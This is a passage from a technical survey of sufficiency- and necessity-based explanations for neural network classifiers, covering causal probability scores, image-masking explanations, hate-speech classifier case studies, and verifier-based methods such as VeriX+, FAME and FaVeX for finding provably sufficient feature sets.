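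$$\text{PNS} = \text{PN} \cdot P(x, y) + \text{PS} \cdot P(x', y')$$

because anyone for whom both claims hold either took the aspirin and has no headache, or took none and has one.

Nobody can observe the same Alice both with and without the aspirin, which makes these quantities hard to estimate in medicine. A network can simply run on both inputs. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, define PNS for a set of features through two such runs. One run keeps $S$ and replaces everything else, and the other replaces $S$ and keeps everything else:

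$$\text{PNS}(S) = \Pr_b\big[\,f(v_S; b_{\bar S}) = f(v) \;\text{ and }\; f(b_S; v_{\bar S}) \neq f(v)\,\big]$$

The replacement values $b$ are the only source of randomness, so PNS is either 0 or 1 when they are fixed at zero. For {1,3}, the first run has the input (1,0,1), which scores 0.5, and the second has (0,1,0), which scores −0.5. The prediction changes only in the second run, so PNS is 1. For {3}, the prediction is also unchanged in the first run, but the second run has the input (1,1,0), which still scores positive, so PNS is 0.

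With uniform binary draws, keeping {1,3} always preserves the prediction. Replacing that pair changes the prediction only if both draws are 0, so PNS is 0.25. With all three features in the set, keeping them gives the original input and replacing them gives a random input, which is negative in three cases out of eight, so PNS is 0.375.

| Features replaced | Can this change the prediction? | Average score after binary draws | PNS, zero baseline | PNS, binary draws |
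|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2} or {3} | no | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | no | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| {1,2,3} | yes | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 |

Both abductive explanations, {3} and {1,2}, have a PNS of 0. This is true of any two abductive explanations with no feature in common, because replacing one leaves the other in place to guarantee the prediction. With binary draws, the whole input has the highest PNS, since PNS has no penalty for size. Any method that maximises PNS, such as the training losses in a later section, therefore needs a separate limit on the number of features.

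PNS can also conflict with intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Ma and colleagues motivate their method with an electrocardiogram in which either of two segments alone is enough for a network to predict a heart attack. Masking the first segment changes the prediction, while masking the second does not, so they regard only the first as necessary. Under the logical definition this combination is impossible, because if the second segment were sufficient, no change to the first could alter the prediction. The combination can arise only when the test covers some replacements but not others, and when restoring more of the original signal can make the network stop predicting the original class. Sufficiency under such a test may be weak evidence about the combinations the test leaves out.

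### Why the definitions come apart

Watson and colleagues trace part of the confusion to an equivalence that holds only in logic. In logic, $x$ is sufficient for $y$ if $x \rightarrow y$, and necessary for $y$ if $y \rightarrow x$. The second statement is equivalent to $\neg x \rightarrow \neg y$, so one can check necessity by confirming either that $x$ is present whenever $y$ is present or that $y$ is absent whenever $x$ is absent.

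The corresponding probabilities, $P(x \mid y)$ and $P(\neg y \mid \neg x)$, can differ. Suppose the eight binary inputs to the running example are equally likely, and let $x$ be the condition $x_3 = 1$ and $y$ a positive prediction. Four of the five positive inputs have $x_3 = 1$, so $P(x \mid y) = 0.8$. Three of the four inputs with $x_3 = 0$ are negative, so $P(\neg y \mid \neg x) = 0.75$. If $x$ is instead the condition $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, respectively.

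Another part of the symmetry between necessity and sufficiency does not hold for causes. If $x$ is logically necessary for $y$, then $y$ is logically sufficient for $x$. Oxygen is a necessary cause of fire, but fire is not a sufficient cause of oxygen.

To cover all these cases, Watson and colleagues leave two choices open. The *context* is the distribution from which one samples cases $z$, and a *factor* $c$ is any condition that a case either meets or fails. They define

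$$\text{PS}(c, y) = P(f(z) = y \mid c(z) = 1), \qquad \text{PN}(c, y) = P(c(z) = 1 \mid f(z) = y)$$

These quantities share their names with Pearl's but are different. Watson and colleagues compare them to the precision and recall of a rule that predicts $y$ whenever $c$ holds. Existing methods correspond to particular choices of context and factor. The precision of an anchor is a PS. A counterfactual explanation, which names a small change that would reverse a decision, is the factor that requires the least change among those with a high PS for the opposite outcome. Pearl's probability of necessity is also a kind of sufficiency, because it measures how sufficient the factor's *absence* is for the opposite outcome. Pearl has no counterpart to the new PN, which measures how much of an outcome a factor accounts for.

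That measure is most useful for a list of explanations. In the running example, with the eight binary inputs as the context, {3} has a PN of 0.8 and {1,2} has a PN of 0.4, so neither is necessary by itself. Every positive input matches at least one of them, so together they have a PN of 1, which means it is necessary that at least one of them holds.

Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, returns such a list. It goes through the factors from the most preferred (usually those with the fewest features) to the least, and estimates the PS of each from samples. It keeps each factor whose PS reaches a threshold, unless it has already kept a preferable one, and then reports the PN of the whole list. On 100 cases from a German credit dataset, with a threshold of 0.9, Anchors returned explanations below the threshold in 14% of cases and LENS in none. LENS goes through every subset of features, so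 it can't be used on raw images. For spam emails, Watson and colleagues reduced the input to about ten components, such as the sender and the subject line.

Two of their text examples show when the hitting-set duality can be trusted. A sentiment network wrongly rated "read book forget movie" as positive. The words "read", "forget" and "movie" together were enough for that prediction, and replacing any one of them with a filler word reversed it. This is what the duality predicts if those three words are the only abductive explanation. The same network rated "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Either "choose" or "even" alone was enough for that rating when a placeholder filled every other position. But replacing only "even" in the full text made the rating positive, so "choose" is not logically sufficient. It appeared sufficient because the test used only one of the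 many possible completions.

### Actual causes in images

Image classifiers behave in the same way, and the theory of *actual causality* offers another way to define explanations for them. The theory, developed mainly by Joseph Halpern and Pearl, is about whether one particular event caused another. In the theory's simplest form, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The general form allows the test to hold other variables at their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) connects this theory with Pearl's probabilities to score individual features.

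Chockler, Halpern, Kroening and colleagues applied the theory to image classifiers by giving each pixel a switch that shows or masks it. The outcome is whether the class stays the same. Because the switches don't influence each other, the general definition of an actual cause reduces to the simple one, a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class. Under Halpern's convention, each part of a cause also counts as a cause, so all three features of the running example are causes of the prediction, though none is necessary by itself.

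Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, build three kinds of explanation from these switches:

- A *sufficient* explanation is a minimal set of pixels that gives the original class when a mask covers all the others.
- A *necessary* explanation is a minimal set of pixels that changes the class when a mask covers it and the rest stays visible.
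- A *complete* explanation is a minimal set that passes both tests.

With a mask value of 0, the running example has the sufficient explanations {3} and {1,2} and the necessary explanations {1,3} and {2,3}. Keeping only {1,3} or only {2,3} also preserves the prediction, so these two sets are also the complete explanations, and they are the smallest sets with a PNS of 1.

Kelly and Chockler state that contrastive explanations are equivalent to their sufficient explanations, but in the running example the contrastive explanations match the necessary ones. The claim holds if one starts instead from the fully masked input, (0,0,0), where the prediction is negative and the minimal sets that can change it are {3} and {1,2}.

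A single mask is a weak test of sufficiency. In one of Kelly and Chockler's images, a small group of pixels was enough for the network ResNet50 to output "ladybug", the class of the whole picture. When they uncovered a few more pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20), the output became "eft", a young newt. With classifiers like this, a sufficient explanation and a necessary one may not overlap. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define a version of sufficiency that must hold for every mask in a collection. If the collection includes every possible replacement, the result is an abductive explanation.

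They also take the network's confidence into account, because a set can preserve the class while losing almost all the confidence. ResNet50 recognised a washbasin in one picture with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient pixels alone gave only 0.04. A *δ-complete* explanation must retain at least a share δ of the original confidence, and a *1-complete* explanation must reproduce it (in practice to four decimal places). The δ-complete explanation of the washbasin gave a confidence of 0.757, higher than the full image. The 1-complete explanation needed more pixels to bring the confidence back down to 0.6, and it covered 82% of the picture.

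Finding minimal sets exactly is intractable, so their algorithm approximates them. A tool called ReX first ranks the pixels by an estimate of their causal responsibility for the class. The algorithm then goes down the ranking, adding each pixel to a masked image and masking it in the original. It stops when the network assigns the right class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second. The result is the top of the ranking and may include pixels that the prediction doesn't need. Since the algorithm checks only two images at each step, it also cannot exclude reversals like the one with the ladybug.

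Kelly and Chockler ran it on three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) and three sets of photographs, including about 4,000 images from ImageNet. It took about 6 seconds per image for the first two networks and 16 for Swin_t. Sufficient explanations, which contain enough pixels to produce the label, covered 4% of the image on average with ReX's ranking and 14% with LIME's. With Grad-CAM, which ranks pixels using the network's internal layers, their size varied greatly between networks, with about 2,600 pixels for ResNet50 and 30,500 for Swin_t. The 1-complete explanations, which also reproduce the network's confidence, covered a similar share of the image with each ranking, at 53% for ReX, 54% for LIME and 59% for Grad-CAM.

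They also recorded the class that remains after masking a complete explanation. For the ladybug it was "leaf beetle". For a colobus monkey it was "guenon", another monkey, and the masked pixels were around the muzzle. This suggests that ResNet50 used the muzzle to tell the two apart, which a sufficient set alone would not have shown. The remaining class was usually fairly close to the original in ImageNet's hierarchy, but for one image that MobileNet had mistaken for an ox, it was "moped". All these results hold only for the single mask value that Kelly and Chockler used.

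### Two scores for one word

Researchers have also applied these ideas to parts of graphs, table attributes and single words, as *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) notes. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) use hate-speech classifiers to show clearly that necessity and sufficiency carry different information. They start from the sentence "I hate women". In a good classifier, the word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

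Balkır and colleagues base their scores on Pearl's definitions. Roughly, a word's necessity is how often the prediction changes when the word is replaced, and its sufficiency is how often the prediction stays the same when the word is kept and other parts of the text change. A language model based on GPT-2 fills each gap with one to seven words. They trained this model only on harmless texts, because a model trained on all texts might complete a sentence about Muslims with something hateful. The classifier would then be right to flag the sentence, whether or not it relied on the word "Muslims". To save computation, they use each altered text in the scores of several words and omit some of the conditions in Pearl's formulas.

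Balkır and colleagues used six BERT-based classifiers, trained on three datasets labelled for either hate speech or abuse in general. They computed the scores of "women" and "Muslims" in explicitly hateful sentences, then measured how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups, such as "I live with two Muslims".

| Training data and labels | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
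|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Higher sufficiency scores on hateful sentences went with more false alarms on harmless ones. The relation is not exact, since a score of 0.71 for "women" went with a 36% error rate and a score of 0.74 for "Muslims" with 78%. But within each group, the scores and error rates follow almost the same order.

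Low necessity scores were linked to a different error. A classifier that gives little weight to the target of a sentence should also flag abuse of people or things that are not protected groups. The Founta classifier, trained on abuse, had low necessity scores (0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims"). It flagged 72% of abusive sentences about individuals and 37% of those about objects, such as complaints about cauliflower. The Vidgen classifier, trained on hate speech, had scores of 0.96 and 0.97 and flagged neither kind. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for sufficiency, because a classifier meant to detect abuse is right to flag abuse of individuals, though wrong to flag complaints about objects.

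Balkır and colleagues also expected classifiers trained on abuse to have lower necessity scores than those trained on hate speech, because abuse can have any target. This held except for the Davidson classifiers and the word "women", where the score was 0.82 for abuse and 0.58 for hate speech. The classifiers are now old, and six classifiers and two words are a small sample.

A single importance score would not have distinguished the two errors. The word "Muslims" had nearly equal SHAP values in the Founta and Davidson classifiers trained on abuse, 0.39 and 0.37. But its sufficiency was 0.82 in the Founta classifier and 0.41 in the Davidson classifier. The Founta classifier also flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims, compared with 22% for the Davidson classifier.

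## Finding a minimal sufficient set with proof

A set of features is robustly sufficient if fixing them preserves the prediction for every allowed completion. With continuous features there are infinitely many completions, so running the network on samples can show that a set is not robustly sufficient but cannot prove that it is. The three-input network was an easy case because setting the free features to 0 always gives the lowest score. In most networks, a feature can raise the score in one context and lower it in another, so the worst completion isn't known in advance, and a proof has to work from the network's formula.

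### Turning the network into constraints

A ReLU outputs 0 when it is off and its own input when it is on, so it is linear in each state. Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding based on this fact. For a unit with input $a \cdot x + b$, the encoding has one linear equation, with an output $y$ and an auxiliary variable $r$, and a binary switch $z$:

$$a \cdot x + b = y - r, \qquad y \geq 0, \quad r \geq 0, \quad z \in \{0, 1\}$$

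$$z = 1 \rightarrow y \leq 0, \qquad z = 0 \rightarrow r \leq 0$$

The variable $y$ holds the positive part of the input and $r$ holds the negative part. The switch stops both from being positive at once. Without it, $y = 5$ and $r = 4$ would satisfy the equation for an input of 1, although the unit outputs 1.

The three-input network has a single ReLU, with output $h$, so its constraints are short:

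$$x_1 + x_2 - 1 = h - r, \qquad s = h + x_3 - 0.5, \qquad 0 \leq x_i \leq 1$$

together with the conditions on $h$, $r$ and $z$. To test a set $S$ at the input (1,1,1), one adds $x_i = 1$ for every feature in $S$, and $s \leq 0$, which means that the other class wins. Any solution is a counterexample, an input that agrees with the actual one on $S$ but gets a different class. If there is no solution, $S$ is sufficient.

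For {1,2}, the first equation becomes $h - r = 1$. If the ReLU is off, $h$ is 0 and $r$ would have to be −1, which violates the constraints. If the ReLU is on, $r$ is 0 and $h$ is 1, so the score is at least 0.5. Neither case allows $s \leq 0$, so {1,2} is sufficient. For {1}, the constraints have the solution $x_2 = x_3 = 0$, which is the counterexample (1,0,0) from the first section.

With more than two classes, the query is whether any other class can score higher than the predicted one. If the features may only move within a ball of radius ε, each free feature gets the bounds $v_i - \varepsilon$ and $v_i + \varepsilon$ instead of its whole domain. Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. Ignatiev and colleagues leave it out because it doesn't change which class has the highest score.

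Once every switch has a value, only linear constraints remain, and standard methods solve those quickly. But the number of ways to set the switches doubles with each ReLU, from 2 for one ReLU to about a million for 20 and more than $10^{30}$ for 100. Solvers rule out most of these combinations without trying them, though every known exact method can still take exponential time in the worst case.

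### Removing features one at a time

The query tests one given set. To find a set from which no feature can go, the *deletion algorithm* starts with all the features and goes through them in some order. It tries removing each feature and asks the solver for a counterexample. If there is none, the feature goes for good. Otherwise it stays. On the three-input network, two different orders produce the two different explanations:

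| | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} |
| First query | {2,3}: no counterexample, remove 1 | {1,2}: no counterexample, remove 3 |
| Second query | {3}: no counterexample, remove 2 | {1}: counterexample (1,0,0), keep 2 |
| Third query | empty set: counterexample (0,0,0), keep 3 | {2}: counterexample (0,1,0), keep 1 |
| Result | {3} | {1,2} |

Each feature needs only one query. If a feature can't be removed from the set, it can't be removed later when the set is smaller, because the old counterexample still agrees with the input on all the other features in the set. This shortcut can fail when features outside the set are replaced with a fixed baseline or random draws.

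Any abductive explanation can result from a suitable order, namely one that goes through all the features outside it first. In the three-input network, the two orders that begin with feature 3 give {1,2}, and the other four give {3}. The difference in size can be much larger. Suppose the ReLU term requires 100 features instead of two:

$$s(x) = \max(0,\; x_1 + \dots + x_{100} - 99) + x_{101} - 0.5$$

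When every feature is 1, the last feature alone is sufficient, and so are the first 100 together. If the algorithm starts with the last feature, it removes that feature and returns the first 100 instead of just one.

The order also affects whether the explanation makes sense to people. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. When the algorithm went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. They accept that the resulting explanation is logically correct but may not give users a reasonable hint about the classification. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre, or with the dark pixels, gave different explanations with the same guarantee. None of these explanations for the digit 1 followed its shape exactly. A 1 often fits inside a 3, so the explanation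 has to include some blank pixels to rule out a 3.

Later methods usually try removing the features with the least influence on the output first, since these are the most likely to be unnecessary. Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

### Why separate checks cannot be combined

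One query per feature is slow for an image with hundreds of pixels. Running the queries in parallel would save time, but their results can't simply be combined, because two features that are each safe to free may not be safe to free together. In the three-input network, freeing feature 1 or feature 3 alone is safe, but freeing both allows the counterexample (0,1,0). Either feature can make up for freeing the other, and a separate check of one keeps the other fixed.

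Unlike decisions to free features, decisions to keep them can safely be made in parallel. Suppose the algorithm has already freed some features, and freeing feature $i$ as well leads to a counterexample. That counterexample still holds if more features are freed, so $i$ must stay in the explanation. Any number of processors can therefore look for features to keep at the same time and add all of them to the explanation.

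A single query can also test several features together. *VeriX+*, a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues, does this with a binary search. It uses the verifier to check whether half of the remaining features can all vary at once. If so, it frees that half, and otherwise it splits the half again. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, this gives the same result as removing the features one by one, but with fewer queries.

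### Searching for the smallest set

The deletion algorithm does not show whether a different order would have produced a smaller explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues find the smallest explanation using the hitting sets from the previous section. Their method collects counterexamples and records which features each one changed. A sufficient set must include at least one changed feature from each counterexample, since otherwise the counterexample would match the original input on every feature in the set and show that the set is not sufficient. The method repeatedly picks a smallest set that meets this condition and tests whether it is sufficient.

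On the three-input network, a possible run is:

1. With no records yet, the smallest candidate is the empty set. The solver returns (0,0,0), which changed {1,2,3}.
2. One feature is now enough to hit the only record, so the method may try {1}. The solver returns (1,0,0), which changed {2,3}.
3. The method may try {2}, which hits both records. The solver returns (0,1,0), which changed {1,3}.
4. The only single feature that hits all three records is 3. The solver finds no counterexample to {3}, so the search ends.

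The answer is certain to be the smallest because every sufficient set must include at least one feature from every record, and no set smaller than the last candidate does. The last two records are the contrastive explanations {1,3} and {2,3}. A weakness is that the number of records can grow exponentially.

In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments, this extra work was practical for small tables. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, finding a sufficient set from which no feature could be removed took 0.32 seconds on average, and finding a smallest sufficient set took 5.14 seconds. For images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, the search for a smallest set never finished within an hour.

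### How hard the smallest set is to find

Bassan and colleagues prove that this difficulty is not specific to one algorithm. They ask whether a network has a sufficient set of at most $k$ features, and the answer depends on the kind of sufficiency.

With a fixed baseline, the question is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set takes only one run of the network, but there are $2^n$ possible sets. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

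The problem is harder under robust sufficiency, because checking even one proposed set means ruling out every possible counterexample. Bassan and colleagues show that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, so it would still require an NP-type search even if a machine answered each of these checks instantly. Probabilistic sufficiency depends instead on how many completions change the prediction. The problem is then NP$^{PP}$-hard, or at least as hard as any problem an NP-type search could solve with instant answers to such counting questions.

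Earlier proofs covered only binary inputs. Continuous inputs seem to raise a new problem, since the numbers in a counterexample might have no short description. Bassan and colleagues avoid this problem by listing which ReLUs are on, as in the encoding above. That list is short, and linear programming can quickly check whether an input matches it.

Even approximating the smallest set is hard in the worst case. For robust sufficiency, guaranteeing a set within a factor of $n^{1/2 - \gamma}$ of the smallest size is also $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, for any $\gamma > 0$. With 10,000 features, that factor can be almost 100. For the other two kinds, guaranteeing even a factor of $n^{1 - \gamma}$ is NP-hard. This is nearly the worst possible result, because returning the whole input already comes within a factor of $n$ of any non-empty set.

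These theorems are about the worst network of a given size, and Bassan and colleagues note that the results don't directly limit the running time of heuristics. Trained networks may be much easier, as the small differences in length on Ignatiev and colleagues' tabular data suggest. Still, the theorems explain why nearly all researchers working on larger networks look only for a set from which no feature can be removed, rather than the smallest set.

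### From twenty units to thousands

In early experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues used networks that classified digits into only two classes, with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units. The fastest solver was a commercial one for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which handles linear constraints with some whole-number variables. It took 53 seconds on average to find an explanation from which no feature could be removed without making it insufficient, and the explanations kept 64% of the pixels. None of the more general logic solvers they tried explained a single digit within an hour.

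*VeriX* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) lets the free features vary only within a ball around the input and passes each query to a verifier built for neural networks. VeriX+ added the binary search and a better feature order. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports that provably minimal explanations were still limited to networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs.

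Another approach is to check whether a set is sufficient using a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges units that behave alike on the inputs in question, such as sigmoid units (whose outputs lie between 0 and 1) that stay close to 1 throughout. It deletes the merged units and passes the next layer the full range of values they could have contributed. The smaller network therefore outputs a range for each class, which always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, the set is sufficient for the original network too.

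If the ranges overlap, the reduced network may be too crude. The method then takes a counterexample from the reduced network and runs the original network on it. If the class changes there too, the feature under test has to stay. If not, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds another 10% each time, so in the worst case it ends up with the original network.

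This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds, still nearly three hours, on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The method helps more when time is limited, because it removes most features early, while the network is small. After 100 seconds on MNIST, it had reduced the explanation to 204 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 409 for deletion on the full network.

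The same experiments tested whether the sets chosen by Anchors and SIS, the two sampling methods from earlier sections, were sufficient. On MNIST, 25% of the Anchors sets and 22% of the SIS sets were, compared with 3% and 0% on CIFAR-10. Anchors scored 97.51% on MNIST in the attack-based test described earlier, even though that test used a much larger ball, with a radius of 0.12 instead of 0.01. The two tests used different networks, and a verifier that works with ranges can reject sets that are sufficient. But an attack can also miss counterexamples, so a high score under attack may be little evidence that a proof exists.

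### FAME: freeing many features with one calculation

FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, addresses the problem that separate checks don't combine. It uses a cheaper kind of proof that replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. A technique called CROWN carries these lines through the network. For each competing class $i$, the result is a linear upper limit on its lead over the predicted class $c$:

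$$f_i(x') - f_c(x') \;\leq\; W^i \cdot x' + w^i \quad \text{for every allowed } x'$$

If the right-hand side stays below 0, class $i$ cannot win. Because it is linear, each feature has a separate effect on it, and the worst effects of several features simply add up. Let $b_i$ be its value at the actual input, and let $c_{ij}$ be the most that feature $j$ can add to it when free. The *batch certificate* for a set $A$ of features is

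$$\Phi(A) = \max_{i \neq c}\Big(b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij}\Big)$$

If this number is negative, all the features in $A$ can vary at the same time without changing the prediction.

In the three-input network, the only competitor is the negative class, and its lead is $-s$. Since $\max(0, t) \ge t$, the score $s$ is at least $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1.5$, so the lead is at most $1.5 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3$. This bound is $-1.5$ at $(1,1,1)$, and each free feature can raise it by 1. The certificate is therefore $-0.5$ when one feature is free and $0.5$ when two are. It guarantees the decision when any single feature varies, and correctly gives no guarantee when the free set is $\{1,3\}$.

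It also gives no guarantee for {1,2}, although those two features are safe to free because {3} is sufficient. The line $t$ approximates the ReLU poorly when $t$ is negative. With the flat line 0 instead, the lead is at most $0.5 - x_3$, which does not depend on features 1 and 2, and the certificate for {1,2} is −0.5. Which features FAME can free therefore depends on how well the lines fit the ReLU.

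**Choosing the features.** Freeing as many features as possible is a *knapsack problem*, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Each competing class $i$ has a limit of $-b_i$, and freeing feature $j$ uses up $c_{ij}$ of it. With two classes there is only one limit, so freeing the features with the smallest $c_{ij}$ first is optimal. With more classes the problem is NP-hard, and FAME uses a heuristic. For each feature, it computes the largest share of any limit that freeing the feature would use up, and it starts with the feature for which this share is smallest.

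Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with budgets of 10 and 20. Three features use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of these budgets, so their largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. FAME frees the third feature first because its largest share is the smallest. It can then free the first feature, which brings the totals to 5 and 11, but it has to keep the second, which would raise the first total to 12, over the budget of 10. In their experiments, a single round of this shortcut produced explanations at most about nine features larger than an exact solver's, in roughly a tenth of the time.

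**Tightening the lines.** The lines fit better when the inputs can vary less. FAME therefore first assumes that at most $m$ features differ from their actual values, without specifying which ones. In the three-input network with $m = 1$, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ never drops below 1, so the ReLU is always on and the line $t$ is exact. After freeing a batch of up to $m$ features, FAME recomputes the lines for inputs where that batch and up to $m$ further features vary. It repeats this with different values of $m$ until it can free no more features. Finally, it tests the remaining features one at a time with the same kind of lines.

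**The gap to a true minimal set.** The final set is sufficient, but it may not be minimal, because FAME frees only the features that its lines prove can be freed. If FAME uses the line $t$ and frees feature 1, it cannot free feature 2 as well, so it returns {2,3} although {3} is enough. To measure this gap, Boumazouza and colleagues first run an attack for each remaining feature. A successful attack proves that the feature has to stay. The number of features without a successful attack is an upper limit on how many FAME kept unnecessarily. They then use VeriX+ with an exact verifier to determine which of those features can be freed.

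They compared this with VeriX+ alone on four small networks, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. The table gives the average number of features, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | Still in doubt | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (14 s) | 225 (9 s) | 44 | 224 (14 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 122 (6 s) | 104 | 114 (34 s) |
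| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (5 s) | 12 | 333 (9 s) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (7 s) | 220 | 322 (138 s) |

Boumazouza and colleagues report the number of features in doubt as the distance to minimality, but the actual distance seems much smaller. The exact search removed fewer than nine features on average from the convolutional MNIST explanations, and at most one from the others. So FAME's sets were nearly minimal on these networks, and most of the remaining time went into proving it.

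One minimal set can be larger than another. Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller than those of VeriX+, but on the fully connected GTSRB network FAME's were about 6% larger. They explain that when the lines are too loose to free a batch, FAME falls back on a binary search that uses the same lines.

They also ran FAME on ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers used as a test case in verifier competitions. The exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. With ε = 2/255, a single round freed on average only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Repeated tightening freed 476, in about 32 minutes per image. However, Boumazouza and colleagues report only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds a step that should only free more. Perhaps the averages cover different images. The explanations keep more than half of the pixels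 in both cases, and nobody knows how many of those are needed.

### When the verifier runs out of time

FaVeX, the method of De Palma and colleagues, keeps the more exact kind of verifier but reuses work between consecutive queries. The verifier uses *branch and bound*, which first tries to prove the prediction with straight lines, as FAME does. If that fails, it picks a ReLU and treats the on and off cases separately, where the lines fit better. In the three-input network, the line $t$ was not enough to free features 1 and 2 together. But if the ReLU is on, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is at least 0, and if it is off, its output is exactly 0. With $x_3 = 1$, the score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so one split completes the proof.

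Consecutive queries in the deletion algorithm usually differ by one feature, so the same splits tend to work again. FaVeX stores these splits and starts the next query from them. To speed up the search for counterexamples, it also keeps the input where the previous search ended, which is close to changing the class, and varies only the newly freed feature. FaVeX begins with a binary search for groups of features to remove. It switches to testing features one at a time once the search has narrowed to a single feature that the verifier fails to free, because large removable groups are then unlikely. With the same verifier, FaVeX was up to 13 times faster than earlier search strategies on networks with 20 ReLUs and up to 16 times faster on networks with 100 ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues credit most of the gain on the smaller networks to the search for counterexamples.

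On large networks, many queries hit the time limit without an answer. Algorithms usually keep the feature when this happens. This is safe, but the explanation then mixes features that matter with features the verifier couldn't settle, which makes it hard to read. De Palma and colleagues report the two groups separately. They also let the unsettled features vary in all later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

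Suppose the verifier frees feature 1 in the three-input network but times out on feature 2. The usual method keeps feature 2 at 1 and then has to find the counterexample (0,1,0) to show that feature 3 matters. FaVeX lets feature 2 vary as well, so (0,0,0) is also a valid counterexample. It reports feature 2 as unknown and feature 3 as decisive, which happens to match the true explanation {3}.

On a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the usual method ran for four hours per MNIST image without finding a single counterexample. FaVeX's version took 74 minutes and marked 207 pixels as decisive and 249 as unknown. But "decisive" is a weaker claim here than in the deletion algorithm, because the counterexample for a pixel may also depend on changes to the unknown pixels, which the explanation includes. Such a counterexample doesn't prove that the pixel has to stay in the explanation when the unknown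 pixels are fixed.

### How large a network these methods have handled

The recent methods save different kinds of work. Merging units makes each query faster, FAME replaces many queries with one calculation, and FaVeX reuses the results of earlier queries. They could in principle be combined, and FAME already passes its sets on to VeriX+. Their running times are hard to compare because the networks, radii and hardware differ. For example, FAME's small networks ran on a laptop processor, while FaVeX used a graphics card.

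| Method | Network | Dataset | ε | Features kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with MILP | 15 or 20 ReLUs | MNIST, two digits | whole domain | 501 of 784 | 53 s |
| VeriX+ | 20 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.05 | 280 of 784 | 14 s |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | 20 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.05 | 224 of 784 | 14 s |
| Merged units | 1,400 sigmoid units | MNIST | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | stopped at 100 s |
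| Merged units | 2 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | stopped at 1,000 s |
| Merged units | 2 convolutional layers | GTSRB | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024 | stopped at 10,000 s |
| FAME, without the last step | ResNet-2B | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 548 of 1,024 | 1,935 s |
| FaVeX | 24,600 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.25 | 255 of 784 | 613 s |
| FaVeX | 230,000 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 4,447 s |
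| FaVeX | 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 733 | 6,533 s |

The largest network here has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many units as the first digit networks. De Palma and colleagues explained its decisions on only three images per dataset. They took the network from research on training networks to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify. The sets are proven sufficient within the ball but not proven minimal, and the MNIST sets keep 58% of the pixels.

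The limit is much lower for proofs that no feature can be removed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* claims such proofs for all three of its networks, provided the search runs to the end and the verifier eventually answers every query correctly. That is a strong condition for sigmoid units, which are not piecewise linear, so the exact encoding from the start of this section doesn't apply to them. Verifiers usually only bound the outputs of these units. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can't prove that a feature is safe to free, so the feature stays in the explanation even if the prediction doesn't need it.

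## Writing sufficiency and necessity into a loss function

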